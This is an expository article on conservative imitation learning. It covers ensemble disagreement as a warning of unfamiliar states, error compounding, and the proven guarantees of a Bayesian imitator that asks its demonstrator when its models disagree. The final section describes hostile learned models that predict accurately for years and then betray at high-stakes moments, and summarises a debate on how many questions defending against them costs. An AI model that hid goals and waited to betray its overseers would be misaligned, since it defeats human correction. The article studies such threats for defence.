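# Conservative imitation learning: using disagreement among learned policies to withhold unfamiliar actions, and what can be guaranteed

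## Why imitators fail in unfamiliar situations, and how disagreement can warn of it

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying a demonstrator, the person or program that supplies the examples, such as a driver, an operator guiding a robot arm, or an existing controller. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, or "state". The goal of learning is to find a policy that matches the demonstrator's. The imitator is the learned policy that runs in the demonstrator's place. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

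In conservative imitation learning, the imitator should hold back in situations where it has poor grounds for predicting the demonstrator. A common way to find these situations is to train several policies, called an ensemble, on the same demonstrations and measure their disagreement, which is how much they differ on what to do.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats copying as supervised prediction. The training data are pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The learner adjusts a policy π to give those actions high probability, usually by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over the pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to a in s. Behavioural cloning needs no reward function or trial and error.

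### How small errors compound

In training, a policy is scored on states that the demonstrator reached, but once it runs, its own actions determine which states come next. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its camera records a view of the road that is missing from the demonstrations of a driver who kept to the lane. The policy's next steering command is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, trace this observation to Pomerleau, who trained a network to steer from camera images in the 1980s and noted that it also had to be shown how to recover from a mistake.

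Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the imitator departs from the demonstrator in the demonstrator's own states. Then

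expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The imitator's extra cost is called its regret. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, its regret is at most 10, and the largest possible cost is 100.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for why the loss can grow with the square of the run's length, T. The chance that the first mistake falls at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and an imitator that can't recover gets all T − t + 1 steps from there on wrong. With the same numbers, the imitator has a 9.5% chance of making a mistake at some point, and a first mistake spoils about half the run on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9.

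A harsher example, a three-state problem from Ross and Bagnell that Brantley and colleagues work through, reaches the full 10. The demonstrator passes through the start state once and never enters a certain side state. If an imitator errs in the start state with probability 0.1, its average error is only 0.001, because the demonstrator spends one step in 100 there. But that error leads to the side state, where the imitator has no examples and can keep erring for the rest of the run, so the expected number of errors is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

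The bound on regret is much lower when mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. Ross and colleagues prove that regret is at most uTε. With u = 1 and the same T and ε, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of recoverability, because ε is now the error rate in the states that the imitator itself visits, and measuring or reducing it requires somebody to say what the demonstrator would have done there. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, collects the demonstrator's choices in the states it reaches, and retrains the learner. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

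Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can reduce the growth of regret from T² to T, for a given number of demonstrations and without further help from the demonstrator. Their analysis bounds the error over whole runs instead of step by step. The result requires that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the policy uses the same rule at every step, and that the true demonstrator is among the policies the learner considers (realizability). If the policy may use an unrelated rule at each step, regret again grows as T².

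The problem is worse for continuous actions such as steering angles, because a learner can match a discrete choice exactly but can only approximate an angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor exponential in T, even in systems that damp out disturbances. They construct two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that a learner cannot tell apart using the data. A policy that imitates well enough to fit the demonstrations destabilises one of them. Widely spread demonstrations remove the problem, and more elaborate policies can reduce it, for example through action chunking, in which the imitator commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance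 in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the possible compounding of errors in ordinary cloning at 2^T and proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces it.

So how fast errors compound depends on the task, and they do not always grow as T². But low error on the demonstrator's states does not guarantee a successful run in any of these settings, so a warning that the imitator has left those states would be useful.

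### Why policies with the same training come apart

Where demonstrations are dense, all members of an ensemble must reproduce roughly the same actions to fit the data, so they agree. Elsewhere, many different actions are consistent with the data, so differences in how the members were built or trained show up as disagreement. The warning therefore depends on introducing such differences, which is usually done in one of four ways.

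Training a neural network begins from random parameters and runs through the data in random order, so different runs settle on different solutions, whose predictions can diverge outside the training data. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers and found that networks trained from different random starts learned distinctly different functions, while successive snapshots from one training run remained similar.

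**Resampled data.** Each member trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the demonstrations, so some pairs repeat and others drop out. Brantley and colleagues build their ensembles this way. For neural networks, resampling seems to matter less than the random start. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) found that, on four classification tasks, resampling contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much to the measured uncertainty as the random seeds did.

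**Dropout** lets one trained network stand in for many by switching off a random subset of its units at each prediction. This saves compute because only one network needs training. Fort and colleagues found that these variants stay close to the original network, so they should provide little diversity, but Brantley and colleagues report that dropout worked well in their imitation experiments.

A Bayesian learner starts with a weight for each candidate policy and multiplies it by the probability the policy gave to each action the demonstrator took. If two candidates agree in every recorded state, the ratio of their posterior weights never changes, however much data arrives, so their disagreement in other states remains. Brantley and colleagues use a small version of this with two actions per state. In a state the demonstrator never visited, the probability of the first action is uniformly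 distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Ten visits with the same action each time would reduce the variance to about 0.006, and a hundred would reduce it to about 0.0001.

In the Bayesian version, the spread in unvisited states follows from the arithmetic, but with neural networks it is not guaranteed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so one has to test whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

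Disagreement among ensemble members does not always mark unfamiliar inputs. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of networks that pass information along the links of a graph, such as a road map. Members with different random starts converged on nearly the same predictions. On a traffic-speed task, their disagreement was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at points in the training data. Increasing the ensemble from five members to ten changed almost nothing.

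Disagreement may also become a less reliable warning as the ensemble's members get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes experiments in which each member was the average of a group of networks. As the groups grew from 1 network to 64, disagreement shrank and became worse at picking out unfamiliar images. Wide single networks showed similar patterns. None of these networks was an imitator, but the warning relies on the same mechanism in imitators.

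### A worked example

Suppose five policies, cloned from the same driving data, each propose a steering angle. On a familiar stretch of road they give 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13. The mean is 0.11. A common measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

(0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) / 5 = 0.0002.

In an unfamiliar place the same five give −0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2. The variance is about 0.106, roughly five hundred times larger, so a cutoff of 0.001 easily separates the two states. The mean is 0.06, an ordinary steering angle, so the averaged command alone would not reveal the problem.

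### Three places to put a cutoff

The 0.001 was picked by hand, and a designer can do the same in practice. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the learner act only while the variance, which it calls the learner's doubt, stays below a fixed number that the designer tunes. But the scale of the scores differs from task to task, and a percentile threshold, q, is more common. The designer computes the disagreement on known data and sets the cutoff so that a chosen share of the scores falls below it. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) uses the 98th percentile of the scores on the demonstrations, so 2% of the demonstrator's own recorded steps lie above the cutoff. If new familiar states scored like the recorded ones, a run of 100 steps would exceed it about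 twice.

A posterior cutoff, α, applies to the candidate policies rather than to scores, and sets how improbable a model of the demonstrator can be and still be consulted. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the third model is kept because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, but the fourth is dropped because it would need a weight of at least 0.05. If the four weights were equal, all four models would be kept. So α is not strictly a quantile, because it fixes neither the share of models kept nor the share of posterior weight they hold. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

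An order statistic over models does not exclude any model in advance. For each possible output, it uses only the s lowest probabilities that the models assign, so a smaller s is stricter. If five models assign an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, then s = 1 leaves 0.02, and a single model can nearly block the answer. With s = 3, the average of the lowest three is about 0.077, so one low probability has much less effect.

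### What happens instead of acting, and two ways to be wrong

When the imitator does not act, a fallback takes over. One fallback is to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and pulls over when it meets a blizzard. Similarly, a text generator can return no answer. Stopping doesn't require anyone on call, but its safety depends on where the system stops. The regret bounded in the paper includes only losses up to the stop, so it leaves out any harm that follows when a car halts in the fast lane.

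The imitator can instead request an action from the demonstrator and use the answer as new training data, as the conservative Bayesian learner of Cohen and colleagues does. It can also hand over control, as in DAgger-style training with takeover. Menda and colleagues justify that fallback by assuming that demonstrators avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are likely to be closer to danger. Both arrangements require a demonstrator who is available and knows what to do in the unfamiliar state.

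Every scheme of this kind trades off two errors. It can trigger the fallback when the imitator would have done fine, or it can let the imitator carry on into trouble. The frequency of the first error in familiar situations is the false-alarm rate. Goel and colleagues call a policy complete if it rarely stops in the environment where it trained, and sound if it incurs little regret before stopping in a changed one. A policy can be sound just by always stopping, or complete just by never stopping, so it needs both properties to be useful and safe. In the steering example, lowering the cutoff from 0.001 to 0.0001 would halt the car on the familiar road, and raising it to 0.2 would let it drive on in the unfamiliar place.

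Tuning has limits because disagreement does not always indicate unfamiliarity. Suppose the demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, and three members of the ensemble steer −0.4 while two steer 0.4. The variance is about 0.154, higher than in the unfamiliar place, although the demonstrator takes both actions. No cutoff on variance can allow action here and still withhold it in the unfamiliar place. Petrazzini and Antonelo warn of this ambiguity for policies that can represent several valid actions, and Menda and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one way of doing things.

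If all five members had instead proposed 0.11 in the unfamiliar place, the variance would have been zero and there would have been no warning. Petrazzini and Antonelo saw something close to this in a simulated racing game, where the variance for one type of learner often stayed below the cutoff even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track.

Several kinds of evidence show how well conservative schemes manage the trade-off. Mathematical proofs bound one or both errors under stated assumptions, and statistical calibration controls the false-alarm rate on data that resemble past data. Simulated experiments, trials with human takeover and failure-detection tests on robots show what happens when the assumptions are not guaranteed to hold.

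## What is proved for a learner that can always ask its demonstrator

The most general proofs concern a learner that can hand any decision back to its demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues define such a learner, a conservative Bayesian imitator, and prove five theorems about it without assuming that the task ever restarts. By their account, all earlier formal work on imitation, including Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound, assumed that the learner could restart the task. That assumption suits a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not a program that takes over a sales representative's email, because nobody can restart a soured relationship with a client, and a simulation, which could be restarted, is unlikely to anticipate everything that clients will want.

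### A setting without restarts

At each step either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly and may depend on everything that has happened so far. In effect the state is the whole history, so the imitator never meets the same state twice. The imitator starts with only a prior and has no separate training phase. It learns from the actions that the demonstrator takes on request, and asks less often as it learns.

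The prior gives each candidate policy, or model of the demonstrator, a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. The list of candidates can be infinite if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one example from the paper, the list contains every program that computes a policy, and the weight halves for each extra bit of program length. The main assumption, called realizability, is that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list.

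### How the imitator decides whether to act

The imitator updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule only at steps where the demonstrator chose the action, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator would do. This means the imitator learns nothing more when it no longer asks the demonstrator.

The learner then consults only the models in a "top set". Models are ranked by posterior weight, and a model is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. The nth model can hold at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n, so the set never has more than 1/α members.

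For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and performs the action itself with that probability. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability of asking:

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a|h), where h is the history so far and the minimum is over the models π in the top set.

Suppose the top set has two members, A and B, and A happens to be the true demonstrator.

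| Action | Model A | Model B | Minimum | Total probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 |
| straight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 |

The minimums sum to 0.8, so θ is 0.2. The last column gives the total probability that each action is taken, either because the imitator picks it or because the imitator asks and the demonstrator picks it. No action is more than 1.2 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Two of the theorems depend on that factor, 1 + θ.

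This rule works even when the demonstrator passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a case where a cutoff on variance failed. Each model gives a probability to every action. If all of them give 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right, the minimums across models sum to 1 and the imitator acts without asking. The imitator asks only when it is uncertain about the demonstrator's probabilities, however random the demonstrator's choices are.

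A single model in the top set can also block an action by giving it probability zero. So as long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. This holds whatever the other models predict, even if some of them are adversarial.

The idea of taking the worst case over the best-supported models comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper is a reinforcement learner, so it pursues reward instead of copying. It keeps enough of the most probable world models to cover a fixed share β of the posterior, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of them. It defers to a demonstrator when a randomly drawn world model and a randomly drawn demonstrator model together predict sufficiently more reward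 than that worst-case value.

Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit of infinite time, the agent performs at least as well as the demonstrator and its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, a high enough β makes the agent unlikely ever to cause that event for the first time. Unlike the performance results, the imitator's theorems give bounds at finite times, though for a problem that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is easier.

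### A travel agency with fussy clients

To illustrate the imitator, Cohen and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who works for a luxury travel agency and looks after three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, she sends four yes-or-no answers to a team that finds one. The answers specify whether it should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and feature, her probability of answering yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator's list includes all 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrators.

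At each step, client 1 makes a request with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise no one makes a request. A client quits if some other pattern of preferences explains the recommendations so far more than 100 times better than the client's own does. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star will therefore quit after a single recommendation of one without.

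With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. About 12,300 of those steps bring a request, so the imitator referred roughly 4% of the requests to the demonstrator.

The posterior at step 1,000 of one run shows how the minimum works. For client 2, the best-supported model gives the four features probabilities of 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1 of being "yes", so the combination no, yes, no, yes has probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.222. Another model differs only in giving the third feature 2/3, which lowers the combination's probability to 0.111. That model has a weight of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but this is far above the cutoff, and no other model in the top set gives a lower probability. The imitator therefore picks the combination with probability 0.111.

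A model that also lowered the second feature to 2/3 would give 0.074, but its weight is slightly too small for the top set. Adding the minimums for the other combinations, computed in the same way, brings the total to 0.37, so at this point the imitator would still refer 63% of client 2's requests to the demonstrator. If α were 10⁻⁶ and the posterior were the same, the model with 0.111 would drop out of the top set, the minimum would rise to 0.222, and the chance of asking would fall to one third.

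The example is an easy test because the list includes the true demonstrator by construction. The next request also does not depend on the imitator's last recommendation, so a mistake cannot lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations.

### The five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator and A the number of possible actions. Theorem 1, on limited querying, bounds the expected sum of θ³ over the whole infinite run:

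E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The probability of asking must therefore shrink toward zero, or the sum would be infinite. The number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if θ at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the expected number of questions would grow like 2√t. In general, the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) s^(1/3), so the expected share of steps with a question tends to zero.

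By Theorem 2, the probability that the true demonstrator stays in the top set forever is at least 1 − α/w. The remaining theorems cover the case where it does.

Theorem 3 concerns how the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The total gap at each step is the sum, over all actions, of the gap between the demonstrator's probability for the action and the probability that the imitator picks it unaided. While the true demonstrator is in the top set, each minimum is at most the demonstrator's own probability, so the total gap equals θ. Under that condition, the expected sum over all steps of the cubed total gap is at most s/(1 − α/w).

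These results need to be read together, because either kind of limit is easy to meet alone. An imitator that always asked would copy the demonstrator perfectly, and one that never asked would satisfy any limit on questions. Every conservative scheme trades off needless use of the fallback against harm from acting. Theorem 1 limits the needless use, and the other results limit the harm.

Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole histories, so they need a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator's behaviour must not depend on which earlier actions were the imitator's. The environment is unfair if clients resent recommendations from software, or if asking causes a delay that clients mind. A demonstrator who becomes careless after a long spell without questions also breaks the condition. Fairness is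 needed because no imitator could reproduce what would happen under the demonstrator if the world reacts to the substitution itself.

Theorem 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each history, take the logarithm of its probability when the imitator runs, divided by its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout. The divergence is the average of this number over the histories that the imitator produces. After t steps it is at most

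t^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

The bound divided by t goes to zero, so the average divergence per step vanishes. The divergence compares the two in the right direction for safety, because it would be infinite if the imitator could produce a history that is impossible under the demonstrator, while a history that only the demonstrator would produce increases the divergence much less.

Theorem 5, on preserving unlikeliness, concerns any event B that a designer might consider bad. Let p be its probability within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, and P the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true demonstrator stays in the top set. Then

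P ≤ t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s/(27p).

The bound falls towards zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(log 1/p)³. The theorem covers every event, so the designer doesn't have to say in advance which ones are bad. It also doesn't assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be, whereas regret bounds such as T²ε assume one for each step. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a bound suits real disasters. A rise from 1% to 2% in the probability of a mishap is usually tolerable, but a rise from one in a billion to 1% may not be, because people deliberately keep the worst outcomes rare.

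### Why squares become cubes

The proof of Theorem 1 begins with sequence prediction in which the learner sees every symbol. Models that predict badly lose posterior weight, so a model that keeps making large errors eventually drops out of the top set. Cohen and colleagues first bound the error of a weighted average of the n best-supported models. The expected sum of its squared errors over all time is at most 6/w + 3.

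Each model in the top set makes up at least a share α of the average of itself and all the models ranked above it. If it makes a large error, that average also has an error, smaller by a factor of no more than 1/α, unless the models above it err in the opposite direction. In that case, the error appears in the average of the models above it. Squaring the errors turns the factor into 1/α², and summing over at most 1/α models adds another factor of 1/α, which gives the 1/α³ in s.

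An imitator sees less than this, because its models differ only in their predictions of the demonstrator's choices, and it observes those choices only when it asks. Suppose θ is 0.1 at some step. The squared disagreement is 0.01, but the imitator asks with probability 0.1, so the expected contribution to the total is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is θ³. The imitator asks less often when the disagreement is smaller, so it collects the data that would settle the disagreement more slowly, and small disagreements can last a long time.

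The proof of Theorem 2 uses the reciprocal of the true demonstrator's posterior weight. When the demonstrator takes an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies this reciprocal by m(a)/d(a), where m(a) is the posterior average of the models' probabilities for a and d(a) is the demonstrator's own. The expected multiplier is Σ d(a) × m(a)/d(a), which is at most 1, so the reciprocal never rises on average. It starts at 1/w, and a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w of ever reaching 1/α. As long as the reciprocal stays below 1/α, the demonstrator's weight is above α, which is enough to put the demonstrator in the top set.

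Theorems 4 and 5 depend on the factor 1 + θ from the table. The product of this factor over all steps limits how much more likely any history can become when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. The logarithm of that product is at most the sum of the θs, and Theorem 1 limits their expected sum, which leads to the KL bound.

For a particular bad event there is a complication. Theorem 1 limits questions only on average, and the event might occur in just those rare runs where the imitator asks far more than usual. If the event has probability P, the average sum of cubes in the runs where it occurs could be as high as s/P. Allowing for this gives

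P × exp(−(t²s/P)^(1/3)) ≤ p,

and solving for P gives Theorem 5. The possibility of an unlucky coincidence between the event and heavy asking is the reason why the bound improves so slowly as p shrinks.

### The bounds applied to the travel agency

In the travel agency, a uniform prior gives w = 1/531,441. The 17 actions are doing nothing and the 16 combinations of answers. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the true demonstrator stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − 5.3 × 10⁻⁹.

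The bound on asking is uninformative for a run of 32,768 steps. The value of s is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰, but θ never exceeds 1, so the sum of its cubes cannot exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asks at every step. The resulting limit on the expected number of questions is 6 × 10¹⁹, compared with about 487 in the simulation. The theorem rules out constant asking only for runs longer than about 10⁵⁰ steps. The KL bound is also about 6 × 10¹⁹, although the factor 1 + θ, which is at most 2, already keeps the divergence below roughly 23,000.

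If an event has a one-in-a-billion probability under the demonstrator over the 32,768 steps, Theorem 5 bounds its probability under the imitator by about 8 × 10⁵², which is no restriction because probabilities never exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is less than e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), a decimal point followed by some 27 billion billion zeros. A much cruder argument gives a better bound at this length. Since 1 + θ is at most 2, an event can be at most 2^32,768 times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. This bound falls below 1 when the demonstrator's probability is less than 2^(−32,768), which has fewer than ten thousand zeros after the decimal point.

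A better constant in Theorem 1 would not fix this. If the θs in a run summed to 487, about what the simulation suggests, multiplying the factors 1 + θ could still give up to e^487, or roughly 10²¹¹. The factor itself is loose, because when θ is 1 the demonstrator chooses everything and no action becomes more likely, yet the bound allows an action's probability to double.

Even in this small example, the guarantee gives strong protection against events that the demonstrator would never cause. If p is zero, P is zero as well, because any multiple of zero is zero. Such an event can happen only if the true demonstrator drops out of the top set, and the chance of that is at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. At any realistic length, though, the guarantee gives almost no protection against events that the demonstrator is merely unlikely to cause. The example's good record with ordinary recommendations was observed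 in simulation, and the theorems do not account for it.

### Choosing α

Lowering α makes the learner less likely to exclude the true demonstrator but makes it ask more questions. The proven upper bound on the probability of exclusion is α/w, and the bound on asking grows as 1/α³.

A designer who will accept a probability δ of losing the true demonstrator has to set α no higher than δw. Substituting this into s gives approximately

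s ≈ 24A/(δ³w⁴).

Cohen and colleagues call the bound's growth with the fourth power of 1/w a weakness of their approach. In the travel agency, s is still about 3 × 10³¹ even with a tolerance of δ = 1%. With a prior over programs, each extra bit in the shortest description of the demonstrator can halve w and so multiply the bound by 16. Error bounds for a full Bayesian average of the models usually grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, which is about 13 in the travel agency. Bounds for the single most probable model usually grow with 1/w itself.

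Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α or on w can be improved, and they call their route to the proof circuitous. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting the demonstrator act for the first N steps and using the resulting posterior as the prior. If half of the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the true demonstrator's weight. About 19 such doublings would raise it from 1/531,441 to nearly 1.

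But the candidates may differ from the demonstrator one at a time, the first at step 1, the next at step 2 and so on, in which case the weight barely changes. Pre-training also does not change the other constants. Even if the true demonstrator began with half of the total weight, s would still be about 8 billion with 17 actions and a 1% tolerance.

Setting α is also difficult in practice, because it depends on w, which the designer does not know. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below w, but say that they have no general guidance on estimating w. In the travel agency example, w is one divided by the number of models. With a list of programs, a designer would have to guess how long a program must be to describe a person. A guess that makes α too large voids the guarantee, and one that makes it too small causes the learner to ask more questions.

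### When the demonstrator is not on the list

A longer list makes realizability more plausible, but it spreads the prior more thinly and lowers w. Cohen and colleagues concede that a human demonstrator is unlikely to match any computer model exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the closest model on the list rarely caused it, but they do not prove this.

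A small change to the travel agency example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a client wants a Michelin star exactly half the time, but the list includes only 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The first "no" eliminates 1. After that, each answer from the demonstrator doubles the weight of one remaining option relative to the other, and the two are equally likely to gain. At first both stay in the top set, and the imitator keeps asking because they disagree. But the ratio of their weights follows a random walk, and after about 2,200 answers on average, one option's weight is 10¹⁴ times smaller than the other's and it drops out. If nothing else is in dispute, the imitator then stops asking and requests a star a third or two-thirds of the time from then on, with no disagreement left to reveal that its model is wrong.

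Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar argument in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to bound the probability that an action causes harm. The true theory of the world keeps enough posterior weight that a cautious choice among plausible theories will not underestimate the danger. They note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws from one source, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the true one in KL divergence. A theory that is closest on average can still give too low a probability of harm in a particular case. Independent draws are also a much easier setting than a single unrepeatable history.

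*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) does not assume realizability, but it relies on resets and changes the goal. Its learner tries to match the best policy available to it, which may be worse than the demonstrator. The paper points out that copying single actions well may not be enough in this case, since the learner may be unable to reach the demonstrator's states or to continue as the demonstrator would from them.

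*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with a measure of similarity between situations. The learner proposes an action, and asks for help if its situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the demonstrator took that action. The bound on the number of questions then depends on the complexity of the class of possible policies rather than on any prior weight.

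*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to earning reward in an environment without resets. Over T steps, the number of questions grows at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This bound is T^(3/4) for one dimension and T^(21/22), which is nearly linear, for ten. The Bayesian imitator's bound is T^(2/3) in any environment.

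Both papers still assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class known to the learner. They also require a deterministic demonstrator, which would exclude the travel agent, and assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

Nobody seems to have published a tighter bound for the Bayesian imitator itself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this imitator to restrain an optimiser, and they quote the sum-of-cubes result unchanged. They describe the imitator as intractable and say it is an open question how to approximate it. The travel agency avoids this difficulty because its posterior splits into 12 separate features, which a computer can track one by one.

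An ensemble of trained networks is the obvious substitute for the top set. They consider it a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of model that the posterior supports. Theorem 2 provides that coverage for the top set by keeping the true demonstrator in it. An ensemble of five networks with different random starts has no comparable guarantee. If all five make the same mistake, the minimum of the probabilities they assign to an action can exceed the demonstrator's, and the proofs no longer apply.

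## How far such guarantees reach when models may be hostile or mistakes irreparable

The theorems about the conservative imitator assume nothing about the wrong models on its list, and some of those models could be hostile as well as inaccurate, since a list of all programs includes programs that pursue goals of their own. Such a program might predict the demonstrator accurately for years, which keeps its posterior weight high, and then recommend a harmful action when it would do the most damage. This is the hardest case of the inner alignment problem, the problem of making sure that a learned model has the goals its training was meant to give it.

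Michael Cohen's 2021 AI Alignment Forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, argued that the imitator solves this problem for an ideal Bayesian learner. As long as the true model stays in the top set, a hostile model can affect the imitator only by disagreeing with the true one, which makes the imitator ask for help. Much of the discussion below the post was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask.

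### A separate betrayal for every decision

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case in the comments. There are N models of a deterministic demonstrator, one true and the rest hostile, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one decision, k, all the hostile models recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one hostile model labels the right action catastrophic, while all the other models recommend it. The learner does not know which decision is k.

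With N = 5, the models split four to one at the first decision, whichever kind it is. The disagreement may be a false alarm from a hostile model or a real warning from the true one, so the learner has to ask. At an ordinary decision, the answer removes only one hostile model, and the next split is just as ambiguous. If k comes late, the learner asks at nearly all N decisions. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a human demonstrator.

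Cohen accepted the conclusion but called the case preposterous as a description of real learning, because most wrong models predict badly. A single observation, such as the paragraph Cohen was writing, would rule out at least half of the models that began with more weight than the truth. As long as each observation rules out at least half of those that remain, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For Christiano's figure, halving would still take 10^14 answers, though one paragraph could rule out far more than half of the models.

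If this phase ends, the surviving models can all predict the demonstrator but differ in when they will betray. Cohen estimated that the number of further questions would be at most proportional to the ratio of the hostile models' prior weight to the true model's. The number might be smaller, because many hostile models would betray at the same high-stakes moments, and one question would expose them all.

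Christiano replied that the hostile models that survived would be competent. Such a model errs less than once in any feasible training period, so ordinary data no longer removes it. It would also avoid moments when many models would betray at once, since a betrayal with a 99.99% chance of discovery is worse than a later one that is less likely to be discovered. If there are two billion such models and the learner will ask only a billion questions, then at some of the two billion best opportunities the chance of a question must be at most one half.

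Cohen answered that the learner does not limit its questions in advance. A betrayal creates a disagreement, which makes the learner ask the demonstrator, so the betrayal fails as long as the true model is among those the learner consults. Christiano's argument applies to a learner with a fixed number of questions, while Cohen's applies to one that asks at every disagreement. Hostile models cannot get a betrayal past the second kind of learner, but they may make it ask more questions than the demonstrator can answer.

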